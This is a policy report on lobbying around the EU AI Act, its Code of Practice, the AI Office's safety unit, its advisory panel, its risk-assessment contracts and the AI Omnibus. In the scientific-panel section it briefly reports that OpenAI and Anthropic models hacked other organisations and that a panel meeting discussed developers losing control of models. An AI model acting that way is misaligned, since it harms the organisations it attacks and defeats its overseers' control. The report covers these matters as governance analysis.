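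Mistral also attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron make an announcement based on it the next. Lobbyists rarely describe their influence so openly, but his account doesn't show that the announcement was related to the AI Act.

In a joint paper in November, the three largest EU governments supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters story published by Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported that developers would publish data sheets on their models and a European body would draw up guidelines. The law itself would deal with uses of AI. The 97 and the 277 do not include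 any of the meetings in Berlin or Paris that preceded the paper. If the watchdog is right about the start-ups, the decisive lobbying took place outside the two institutions its figures cover.

### What the negotiators agreed

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. They had settled the rules for general-purpose AI within the first 22 hours of talks. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over that of the three governments.

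According to EUbusiness, every developer of a general-purpose model has to draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of its training content. Developers of high-impact models that pose a "systemic risk" may also have to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave), report serious incidents to the Commission, ensure cybersecurity and report on energy efficiency. Breaking the Act's rules can lead to fines.

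| Issue | Positions before the deal | Deal of December 2023 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for developers of models | Parliament for; France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct | Duties in the law | Parliament, and non-profits of both kinds |
| Special tier for the most capable models | Google against; Microsoft wanted duties for this tier only | Stricter duties for systemic-risk models, lighter ones for the rest | Safety groups, and partly Microsoft |
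| Independent outside checks | Under discussion in October; Microsoft against | Not among the listed duties | Companies |
| Checks on fundamental rights | Parliament for | Removed, according to the watchdog | Companies |
| Disclosure about training data | Parliament for; Google, Microsoft and Meta against | Detailed summaries required | Copyright holders |
| Environmental reporting | Parliament for; Microsoft preferred "energy efficiency" | Energy efficiency, for systemic-risk models | Microsoft |

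Safety groups got more of what they wanted from the deal than digital-rights groups did. The stricter duties for the most powerful models are close to what safety groups wanted, except that they leave out the compulsory outside assessment the Future of Life Institute had been asking for since 2022. Digital-rights groups lost the fundamental-rights checks, but they were more upset about live facial recognition in public. A policy adviser at European Digital Rights said it was hard to be excited about a law that took steps to legalise it, according to Sawt Beirut International's *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal*. ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023) reported that BEUC called the result "underwhelming" and that Amnesty International said the EU had "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance". A single figure for civil society's access can't explain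 why the results differed this much between civil society groups.

### Did industry's access decide the outcome?

*Byte by byte* stated in its opening pages that the largest companies had "largely succeeded in preventing much-needed requirements" for foundation models, but later described the issue as still under heated discussion. The first claim turned out to be wrong, since the deal did impose requirements.

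In *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, a statement published during the final talks, Corporate Europe Observatory said that lobbying had already secured a victory even if the institutions reached a compromise, and pointed to the rule on high-risk systems. In late October the negotiators had agreed in principle that companies could assess for themselves whether a system in a high-risk area posed a significant risk, despite a critical opinion from Parliament's legal service. Companies had lobbied hard for this and got much of it, but this dispute was separate from the one over foundation models, and winning it didn't make the prediction about those models correct.

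After the deal, Corporate Europe Observatory began to argue that the rules had been diluted, and there is a good case for this. It says that negotiators deleted most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed and that the stricter rules apply only to models above a threshold of computing power. By its account, GPT-4 was the only system in the world above that threshold in March 2024. The Future Society had estimated in autumn 2023 that about ten companies would fall into the top tier then under discussion. The two estimates use different definitions, but if both are roughly right, the strictest rules went from covering about ten companies to covering one. Mistral's director, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

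Others who followed the talks saw a defeat for the companies. ANSA noted that the German, French and, to some degree, Italian governments had wanted weaker rules for high-impact models. DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, complained that the "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had reversed the law's approach. In *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the deal, co-rapporteur Brando Benifei looked forward to "effective rules for the most powerful models". All three speakers had an interest: Mensch had customers and investors to reassure, DigitalEurope was preparing to argue for lenient enforcement, and Benifei was defending his own work.

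The meeting counts are compatible with either result, so they give little reason to believe in one rather than the other. If the duties had disappeared, 84 meetings out of 97 would have looked like the explanation. The duties survived in a weaker form, and the same 84 meetings are now used to explain the weakening.

Comparing the institutions is more informative. MEPs held two-thirds of their AI meetings with industry, yet Parliament wrote the duties for foundation models, and its negotiators walked out of a meeting in November rather than give them up. Industry's access clearly didn't stop MEPs from regulating, though it may have softened what they proposed. In March the co-rapporteurs wanted to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and by June Parliament had replaced this with a separate and lighter set of duties. The watchdog attributes the change to lobbying between those months. But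 it may also reflect opposition from the EPP, whose votes mattered. Its member Axel Voss objected that the first plan would catch many activities "that are not risky at all".

The specific changes to the text are better evidence of influence than the meeting totals. Microsoft asked in writing for the removal of independent experts, and the duties in the deal include no outside auditor. It also asked for "energy efficiency" in place of "environmental impact", and the deal refers to energy efficiency. Microsoft wasn't the only possible cause, because the US government had also lobbied for looser rules on independent experts, and France had its own reasons for sparing Mistral. Still, lobbying by companies and friendly governments is probably why safety groups didn't get the outside assessment. The companies' lead in meetings was a poor guide to whether the deal would include any binding duties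 at all.

### Did talk of extinction help the companies?

Some critics think that safety groups' central concern, the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, gave companies part of their access. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the focus on this existential risk gave large technology firms "a good way of creating access at a political level". The watchdog argues that it also let them make voluntary commitments about the distant future and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. If so, a safety group that made its case well could also help its opponents get meetings.

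Kayser-Bril (2026) develops the argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin digital-rights group. Tobacco companies responded to the threat of regulation by casting doubt on evidence of harm. AI companies, he writes, instead advertise a much larger future harm, which makes present harms look small and the companies seem like the only ones able to control the technology. His main European example is Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. In September 2023 she repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. He adds that she pushed to water down the AI Act "a few months later", though the gap was more than two years if he means the AI Omnibus.

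Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in one day in 2023. His meeting with Thierry Breton led to the announcement of an "AI Pact", a set of non-binding commitments for the period before the AI Act applied. The heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had little need to argue that AI could cause extinction to get appointments a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. The company papers quoted in *Byte by byte* are about costs, copyright, outside experts and who should be responsible for compliance.

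The argument is harder to reconcile with what happened to the law. In April 2023, MEPs working on the Act responded in a letter (European Parliament, 2023) to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. They cited the appeal by name, shared some of its concerns and rejected its more alarmist statements. They also wrote that the Act, which they had designed around specific high-risk uses, needed additional rules for powerful general-purpose systems. Lawmakers rarely say in writing that a safety group has their attention, and in this case the group got it through an open letter, which no meeting log would record. The MEPs asked for more binding rules, which is the opposite of what the critics fear.

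The MEPs also did not have to accept the institute's view of the future to reach it. Three months later, Benifei told Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*, that reality was about "what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios". He later defended the duties for foundation models in the trilogues.

By October the negotiators were discussing a tier for models whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood". *Byte by byte* contrasts this with the experience of Thomas Metzinger, an ethics professor who had proposed red lines for uncontrollable AI in a Commission expert group less than five years earlier and found that nobody took him seriously. Worry about advanced AI had evidently become respectable, and Google responded by asking for the tier to be removed. If a company had been using fear of powerful AI to escape regulation, it would have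 had to fight a rule that the same fear had helped to produce.

Both effects could have occurred, with executives gaining invitations while MEPs found a reason to regulate. Minutes would test this better than meeting counts, and some exist. The Commission's first reply to Vranken left out the papers on OpenAI's meeting with Vestager's cabinet on 31 March 2023, nine days after the institute published its call for a pause. He noticed, and the Commission then sent him the minutes.

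## The Code of Practice and the AI Office: access that the logs do not record

In December 2023 negotiators gave the developers of general-purpose AI models duties under the AI Act, but left much of the practical detail to a Code of Practice. Outside experts wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025. Companies and non-profits tried to influence the Code mainly through working groups, written comments and closed workshops, and the meeting logs cover hardly any of this. The logs also do not show that people from AI safety organisations now advise and do research for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

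### Who could comment on the Code

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risks from the most advanced models, how to reduce them by technical means, and how companies should govern them. According to the European Commission's call for participants, companies, campaign groups, copyright holders and academics could apply until 25 August 2024. Those admitted joined a plenary and chose one or more working groups, which met only online. Participants could comment on each draft at a meeting or in writing within two weeks, and the chairs then revised the text.

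Companies that develop the models could also attend separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in every drafting round, because they were the Code's "main addressees". The first workshop was on 23 October 2024. The AI Office promised to write minutes and make them available to all participants.

The European Commission says around 1,000 stakeholders took part. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that more than 1,000 applied and that the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations. Both participation figures may be right if many organisations sent several people.

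| Channel | Who could use it | Public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation, summer 2024 | Anyone | Number of submissions (almost 430) and overall results |
| Plenaries and working groups | Admitted participants | Dates and topics |
| Written comments on drafts | Admitted participants | Number of responses (354 on the first draft, 336 on the second) |
| Provider workshops | Model developers | Some dates; minutes intended for participants only |
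| Meetings with AI Office managers | Anyone a manager agreed to see | None required before January 2025; log entries and minutes since then |
| Private contact with chairs and vice-chairs | Anyone they agreed to see | None required |

The Commission's disclosure rules apply to its own officials. The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code were outside experts, so they had no duty to log the people who contacted them. A safety group, or a company such as Google, could have attended every working group, commented on every draft and phoned a vice-chair each week without appearing in the logs.

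### The watchdogs' investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation into the drafting of the Code at the end of April 2025, while the chairs were still working on the final version. They had interviewed participants, some anonymously, and seen confidential papers that Microsoft and Google had sent to member states. They concluded that model developers had "structural advantages" and had successfully lobbied for a weaker Code.

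The reported invitation list for the provider workshops included some 30 to 35 developers, fifteen of them American companies. They could talk directly to the chairs, while the other 350 or so organisations could not attend. In the working groups, Corporate Europe Observatory reported, these organisations had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, where other participants voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. During the meetings, participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Sources said that they never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to a staff member of the rights group Article 19, the AI Office said that only minor changes were still possible.

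Google, by contrast, objected in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholder organisations did outnumber developers by roughly ten to one. A count of participants would therefore make the developers look marginal, even though they had the best opportunity to talk to the people writing the Code.

The Commission rejected the criticism. Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said nobody had received "structural favouring" and everyone "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own call for participants, which offered the workshops only to developers. The Commission could have argued more convincingly that only developers would have to follow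 the Code and that its drafters needed to know what was technically feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the watchdogs that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society.

The lobby papers are stronger evidence of influence than the workshops. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the list of risks that developers must assess to a list of optional ones. The third draft made that change. It also softened the copyright rules. Developers who used other people's datasets no longer had to carry out "copyright due diligence" and only had to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about the datasets.

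In both cases, what the companies wanted is on record and the text changed in their favour. It is less clear that the chairs would otherwise have kept the stricter wording. Some may have decided for themselves that compulsory testing should focus on the most severe risks, which would explain the change on discrimination but not the one on copyright.

### The complaint about the consultants

The watchdogs also objected to the contractors that supported the AI Office during the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders said the contractors prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. With hundreds of comments to condense, their summaries could affect which ones the drafters noticed.

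All three had ties to model developers. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's paying corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the watchdogs that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem. The watchdogs gave no example of a comment that the contractors had distorted or left out.

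Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that in early June 2025 the two groups took their concerns to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, saying that the Commission had failed to respond. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025), they argued that the Commission's own tender terms excluded contractors with conflicting interests that could harm their work, and that the Ombudsman had warned in a 2020 case about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

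No published result of the complaint has turned up. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, none of them about the consultants' contract. One concerns possible gaps between the Code and the Act, including on energy reporting. It appears to be the case an MEP brought, described in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Anjinho may have closed the watchdogs' complaint or decided not to investigate it. Either way, the complaint is an allegation and doesn't count as a finding against the Commission.

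### The last weeks before publication

The most valuable access may have come after the third draft, when the chairs were finishing the text in private. On 30 June 2025, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had been given bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year, and Oueslati worked for The Future Society.

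The Commission published the Code on 10 July. A group of MEPs, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, then complained that nobody had consulted Parliament on significant late changes, while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". Their letter, which Andrews quotes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, alleged that the Commission had let public transparency measures be removed at the last minute and provisions on assessing and reducing risk be weakened.

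These critics all wanted a stricter Code, and the word "reportedly" suggests that the MEPs were relying on someone else's account. A researcher could check part of the story in the logs, which should list any bilateral meetings that AI Office managers held with these companies between May and July, with minutes, but would not include an email with the draft attached.

### What the safety groups did and what they got

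Some of the people who drafted the Code came from the safety field. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. One of his vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, founder of the KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit that works on AI risks. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of the governance group. He served as an independent expert, not as the centre's representative, and had to deal with comments from hundreds of participants. Even so, the centre's count of one reported high-level meeting with the Commission leaves out his part in writing the rules.

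Other safety groups put pressure on the Commission in public. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told the watchdogs that the Commission was trying to be friendly to business but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some people in the EU judged the Code's success by whether the big technology companies signed it, which let the companies threaten not to sign unless they got a weaker text. They wrote that the Commission could instead give the Code general validity across the EU, whether or not the companies agreed.

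It is much harder to connect particular wording to a particular group. SaferAI, for example, may have supplied a paragraph on risk thresholds, or it may have had no effect on the text. To find out, a researcher would need to compare its dated written comments with each draft.

The final Safety and Security chapter kept the risks that safety groups care about most. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Andrews adds that developers must describe how much systemic risk they would accept and estimate when their models might exceed the highest risk tier.

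The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluations. A developer can skip them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Future of Life Institute therefore got part of the outside assessment that the 2023 deal had left out, although this may be because the chairs already wanted outside evaluation.

An anonymous employee of a non-profit working on AI governance said that companies had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is consistent with that remark. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on copyright and transparency.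 Meta isn't on the list.

Some civil society groups did not share the safety groups' gains. Groups concerned with discrimination wanted it kept on the compulsory list, but the third draft removed it. The 2023 deal had produced a similar split. Benifei said that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final Code, but that developers had also "obtained important concessions". A technology trade association thought the result was still too prescriptive.

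### Do officials in the safety unit share the groups' outlook?

The AI Office has a separate unit for AI safety. Many of its officials have links to effective altruism, and the movement's catastrophe-focused agenda "holds increasing sway", according to Bertuzzi (2026), whose article *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* was published in March by the regulatory news service MLex. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many consider advanced AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. Bertuzzi contrasts this approach with a tradition of AI ethics centred on human rights.

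A "link" could be a job at an organisation that effective altruists fund, a training fellowship, or attendance at one conference. Public information about individual officials is mostly limited to where they used to work. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* named three early recruits to the unit: Jan Brauner, from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND; Simon Möller, from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from the UK's AI Security Institute. This employment history doesn't show whether any of the three is an effective altruist. Transformer also disclosed that the Future of Life Institute is a donor to its publisher.

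There is some evidence of a shared recruitment channel. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that came out of effective altruism, has a job board page titled *European Union, AI Office*. The page includes the AI Office among places with roles that could be "particularly promising for helping AGI go well". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks. People who find a vacancy through the job board may well already worry about catastrophic risk.

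The AI Office's hiring conditions may have the same effect without any effort by safety groups. Recruits must be EU citizens, and recent vacancies offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, far less than the leading AI companies pay. An engineer who accepts such a pay cut probably has a strong reason to want the job, and worry about the technology is a likely one.

No direct reply to Bertuzzi's report from the officials concerned has turned up. The closest available official description of the unit comes from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who told an MEP in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). But the MEP had asked about numbers and technical capacity, and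 a technical background does not show whether someone is an effective altruist. Fortune (2026) later reported, at the end of July, that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

Lobbying means that an outside organisation tries to obtain a decision from an official, so the AI Office is not being lobbied when it hires people with a particular outlook. A safety group has little reason to request a meeting with an official who already believed, before joining the Office, that loss of control was the main danger. The shared outlook may still help the group, because the official may trust its evidence or answer its emails sooner. A group may therefore have few meetings either because officials ignore it or because they already share its views. The same reasoning applies to Google and officials who used to work there.

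The unit's priorities may also come from the law. The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for models with systemic risk, and the safety unit has to enforce those duties. However, the Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so officials still have to choose how to divide their attention between weapons and discrimination.

### The scientific panel

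In June 2026 the Commission appointed two advisory bodies for the AI Act: a Scientific Panel of 60 experts and an Advisory Forum of 174 members from industry, civil society and academia (Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026)). The panel advises on how to test and classify general-purpose models and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks.

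Several of its members come from safety organisations. Its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, was executive director of The Future Society in 2024. The US Center for AI Safety announced the appointment of its research scientist Mantas Mazeika (CAIS, 2026). The members also include Anderljung, Adam Gleave (co-founder of the safety research non-profit FAR.AI) and Marius Hobbhahn (co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour).

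The European Commission says that most of the panel's 60 members work in academia, and ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counts ten of its own among them. Some members could be classified as either academics or "safety people". The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, is a professor at the University of Cambridge who has spent much of his career on catastrophic risks. Any percentage for "safety people" on the panel would depend on how a researcher classified such members.

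Four members (Bengio, Anderljung, Matthias Samwald and Céline Castets-Renard) had already helped to write the Code as chairs or vice-chairs. They now advise the AI Office, which applies it. Their expertise is useful, but the office may hear much the same views at both stages.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, on how well people can monitor models, and on AI systems that improve themselves. Safety groups had been raising these subjects for years, but the meeting could have had the same agenda without their influence, since Fortune had reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic models had hacked other organisations.

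Panel members also meet people whom lobbyists find hard to reach. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 18 November the panel's leaders discussed cooperation with the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states. The same issue describes an open letter in which The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French group CeSIA called on EU leaders to fully enforce the Code and the Act, if necessary with fines and the removal of models from the market. Moës sits on the panel in a personal capacity, and nothing suggests that he promoted the letter there. But his seat gives him access to national officials that The Future Society could not get just by asking the Commission for a meeting.

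The panel discloses more about its members than the AI Office does about its staff. Under the rules on EUR-Lex, experts must be independent of AI providers and publish declarations of interests, which the Commission posts with their biographies. The independence requirement covers ties to companies, so working for a non-profit that campaigns on AI doesn't by itself disqualify anyone.

### The safety contracts

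The AI Office also pays outside organisations to help it assess models. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported that the Commission had opened a €9 million tender with six lots in May 2025.

| Subject | Advertised value | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors include the Centre for the Governance of AI |
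| Cyberattacks | €2 million | Not found |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not found |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead not found; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as bias and discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit and others |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Not found |

About three-quarters of the money was for the four risks that the final Code made compulsory, and 13 per cent was for sociotechnical risks. This split fits Bertuzzi's account of the AI Office's priorities, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that officials bought help with the risks they expected developers to have to assess.

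FAR.AI's consortium will work closely with the AI Office for three years. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), it will run workshops with the office, propose risk thresholds, test models and regularly brief the Commission on new developments. SaferAI will be in regular contact with the regulator, though it has no reliable meeting count. Much of that contact probably won't appear in the logs, because of the exemption for requested expertise.

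The watchdogs' objection to Wavestone partly applies here too. SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI have their own policy views, and stricter testing rules could bring them more work. Their conflict is less direct because they don't sell services for Microsoft's products, but anyone who wanted Wavestone's interests declared should want theirs declared too. FAR.AI has a further complication, because its co-founder sits on the panel that advises the AI Office on evaluation methods. Technopolis Group, the contractor for sociotechnical risks, says it had already supported the preparation of the Code.

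Companies have gained advisory roles as well. In June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. Four watchdogs raised concerns about conflicts of interest, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). According to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), the case concerns whether the appointment followed the Commission's rules on staff and special advisers.

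### What the Commission would have to disclose

To measure lobbying on the Code, researchers would need each draft and participants' written comments on it, with names and dates. They could then trace copied wording, as LobbyPlag did with amendments to the data protection law. Minutes of the provider workshops would show what developers said to the chairs, and a log of the chairs' private contacts would cover much of the remaining lobbying. The most useful documents on the contracts would be the contractors' declarations of interests, the full list of subcontractors and the reports they deliver.

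Officials' outlook is harder to measure, and asking about their beliefs would be intrusive. The Commission could instead publish how many of the safety unit's staff came from AI companies, safety non-profits, universities and governments, and how many had held grants or fellowships from the main funders in the field. Researchers could then check whether the share of the unit's tests and information requests that concerns catastrophic risks changes as the mix of staff changes.

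Even a close match could mean that the office had hired specialists to work on priorities it already had. To show that officials' outlook changed a decision, a researcher would need internal papers in which those officials weighed one risk against another. The AI Office doesn't routinely publish such papers, so the researcher would have to request them under Regulation 1049/2001.

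## Whom Parliament's lead negotiator met on the AI Omnibus, 2025–2026

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would amend the AI Act, in November 2025. Parliament and the Council worked on it while the AI Office was preparing to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Two parliamentary committees shared the file, so Parliament had two rapporteurs. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) named them in January: Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, for the civil liberties committee, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, for the internal market committee. McNamara also co-chaired Parliament's working group on the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act, which gave safety groups and AI companies a reason to meet him before the Omnibus was proposed.

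All MEPs must now publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists, and McNamara publishes more than most. MP of the Week, a website that copies Parliament's data every Monday, listed 187 of his meetings on its page *Michael McNamara* (2026) by 8 June 2026, the earliest from September 2024. The totals in the site's *Methodology & caveats* give an average of about 90 per sitting MEP.

### Three safety groups in 187 meetings

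McNamara met the Future of Life Institute on 21 February 2025 about the implementation of the AI Act, Pour Demain on 6 March about the Code of Practice, and SaferAI on 7 November about "Funding AI reliability". No other AI safety group appears by name in his log. He met OpenAI three times, Meta three times and Anthropic twice. He therefore had eight meetings with these companies and three with safety groups, but the ratio depends on what a researcher counts.

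| Entries counted in McNamara's log | Future of Life Institute, Pour Demain, SaferAI | OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 8 |
| Since January 2025 | 3 | 5 |
| Linked to the Transparency Register | 1 | 3 |
| Subject includes "AI Act" | 1 | 2 |
| Subject includes "Code of Practice" | 1 | 0 |
| As rapporteur on the AI Omnibus | 0 | 1 |

The start date matters because all three companies had introductory meetings with McNamara in the first half of December 2024, and leaving out those days removes three of their eight meetings. The safety groups have more meetings than the companies only in a search for "Code of Practice", and only by one. The companies may well have raised the Code in meetings that McNamara's office logged as "AI policy" or "AI & simplification".

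Three companies are also too few to represent the industry. By a hand count, 70 of the 187 entries mention AI in the subject line. Fifteen of those record meetings with companies that develop general-purpose models: the three above plus Alibaba, Amazon, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral. Developers therefore had five times as many meetings on AI as safety groups. However, the Future of Life Institute had one meeting on AI with McNamara, the same number as Microsoft or Mistral.

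### The 19 meetings on the Omnibus

McNamara logged 19 meetings as rapporteur on the AI Omnibus, from 3 February to 16 April 2026. He named the other party in 18 of them, and none was a safety group.

| Type of organisation | Entries | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5 | Adobe, IBM, Mastercard, OpenAI, Tagesspiegel |
| Trade and professional associations | 11 | Including DOT Europe, Orgalim, the European Banking Federation and the Standing Committee of European Doctors |
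| Civil-liberties groups | 1 | Civil Liberties Union for Europe |
| Public authorities | 1 | Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator |
| No name | 1 | Unknown |

Few of these organisations build AI models. Most represent businesses or professions that use AI, such as banks, accountants, doctors and makers of household appliances. This fits a law that mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI. They also did not all want the same thing. Counting all 16 companies and associations as "industry" would group the TIC Council, which represents companies that test and certify products, with firms that wanted fewer checks.

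The main work on Parliament's own text was over by the time some of these meetings took place. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the two committees adopted their joint report on 18 March, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March. McNamara met the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and OpenAI between those votes, on 23 and 24 March. Either organisation could still have influenced what he did in the trilogues. Eleven other meetings on the file took place before the day of the committee vote, when amendments were easier to get.

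The nameless entry, dated 4 February 2026, has a link to the register but no organisation in the copied data. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society are both registered, so the missing name could be a safety group's, but it is more likely to be Google's. McNamara's log has another blank from February 2025, and the logs of two other negotiators, in MP of the Week's *Brando Benifei* (2026) and *Markéta Gregorová* (2026), have three more between them. Google is one of the busiest lobbyists in Brussels, yet it isn't named in any of these three MEPs' entries since January 2025. In MP of the Week's *Axel Voss* (2026), Google is named in entries it shares with other organisations. This looks like a copying error that drops "Google" only when it stands alone. Parliament's official meetings page should have the name, so it would be safer to recount from there before publishing the figure.

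### Why names in the log don't match the register

McNamara's log labels both Pour Demain and SaferAI "not in register". MP of the Week uses this label when Parliament's data don't include a register number for the organisation, which can happen even if the group has registered.

Benifei met SaferAI on 2 September 2025, and his log lists it as "SaferAI", with a link to its register entry. McNamara met the group two months later, but his log lists it as "Safer-AI", with no link, probably because of the extra hyphen. A researcher who searched for the official name would miss McNamara's meeting, and one who counted only linked entries would miss both that meeting and Pour Demain.

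Company names are also recorded inconsistently. OpenAI appears in McNamara's log as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" and "Open ai", Meta as "Meta" and under the long name of its Irish subsidiary, and Anthropic as "Anthropic, PBC" and "Anthropic AI". The site's count of 172 distinct organisations that McNamara met treats each spelling as a separate organisation, so these three companies count as six. Even correctly spelled names sometimes lack a link. "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" has one in December 2024 but not in June 2025.

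A link can also point to the wrong organisation. The record industry's international association, IFPI, appears without a link in February 2025. Two later entries, one of them on the AI Omnibus, name and link to IFPI's Greek national group. Somebody in McNamara's office probably chose the wrong entry from a list, although he may have met Greek record companies twice. An automatic count would credit both meetings to the Greek group, with no sign of a mistake in the data.

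Of McNamara's meetings, 49 per cent link to a register entry, compared with 56 per cent of Gregorová's, 70 per cent of Benifei's and 73 per cent of Voss's. A missing link isn't always a mistake, because foreign governments and other public authorities don't have to register. But Kergueno found that only slightly more than half of MEPs use organisations' official names. His employer appears in logs as "Transparency EU" and "TI Europe" as well as under its registered name. Missing links and inconsistent names make it difficult to match MEPs' meetings to the register's data on each lobbyist's type, staff and money, as researchers can do for Commission meetings.

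The safest way to find a small set of groups is to search for part of each name, such as "demain" or "safer", and read the results. Classifying every organisation in Parliament's 65,238 entries would take far longer, so any percentage for "industry" or "NGOs" across all MEPs depends on how the analyst treated the unlinked half.

### The same count for other MEPs

McNamara was one of fourteen MEPs with a formal role on the file. Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* lists the two rapporteurs and twelve shadow rapporteurs. Three of the shadow rapporteurs are useful comparisons: Benifei, the Italian social democrat who had been co-rapporteur on the original AI Act; Gregorová, a Czech Green; and Voss, the German EPP member whose office had praised the Future of Life Institute in 2022. David Cormand, a French Green, had no formal role on the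 AI Omnibus, but MP of the Week's *David Cormand* (2026) lists several meetings on it.

| MEP | Role on the AI Omnibus | Entries with the AI Omnibus code | Safety groups among them | Safety groups in other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara | Rapporteur | 19 | None named | Future of Life Institute, Pour Demain, SaferAI |
| Benifei | Shadow rapporteur | 2 | The Future Society | Future of Life Institute (three times), SaferAI |
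| Gregorová | Shadow rapporteur | 5 | None | None since February 2025 |
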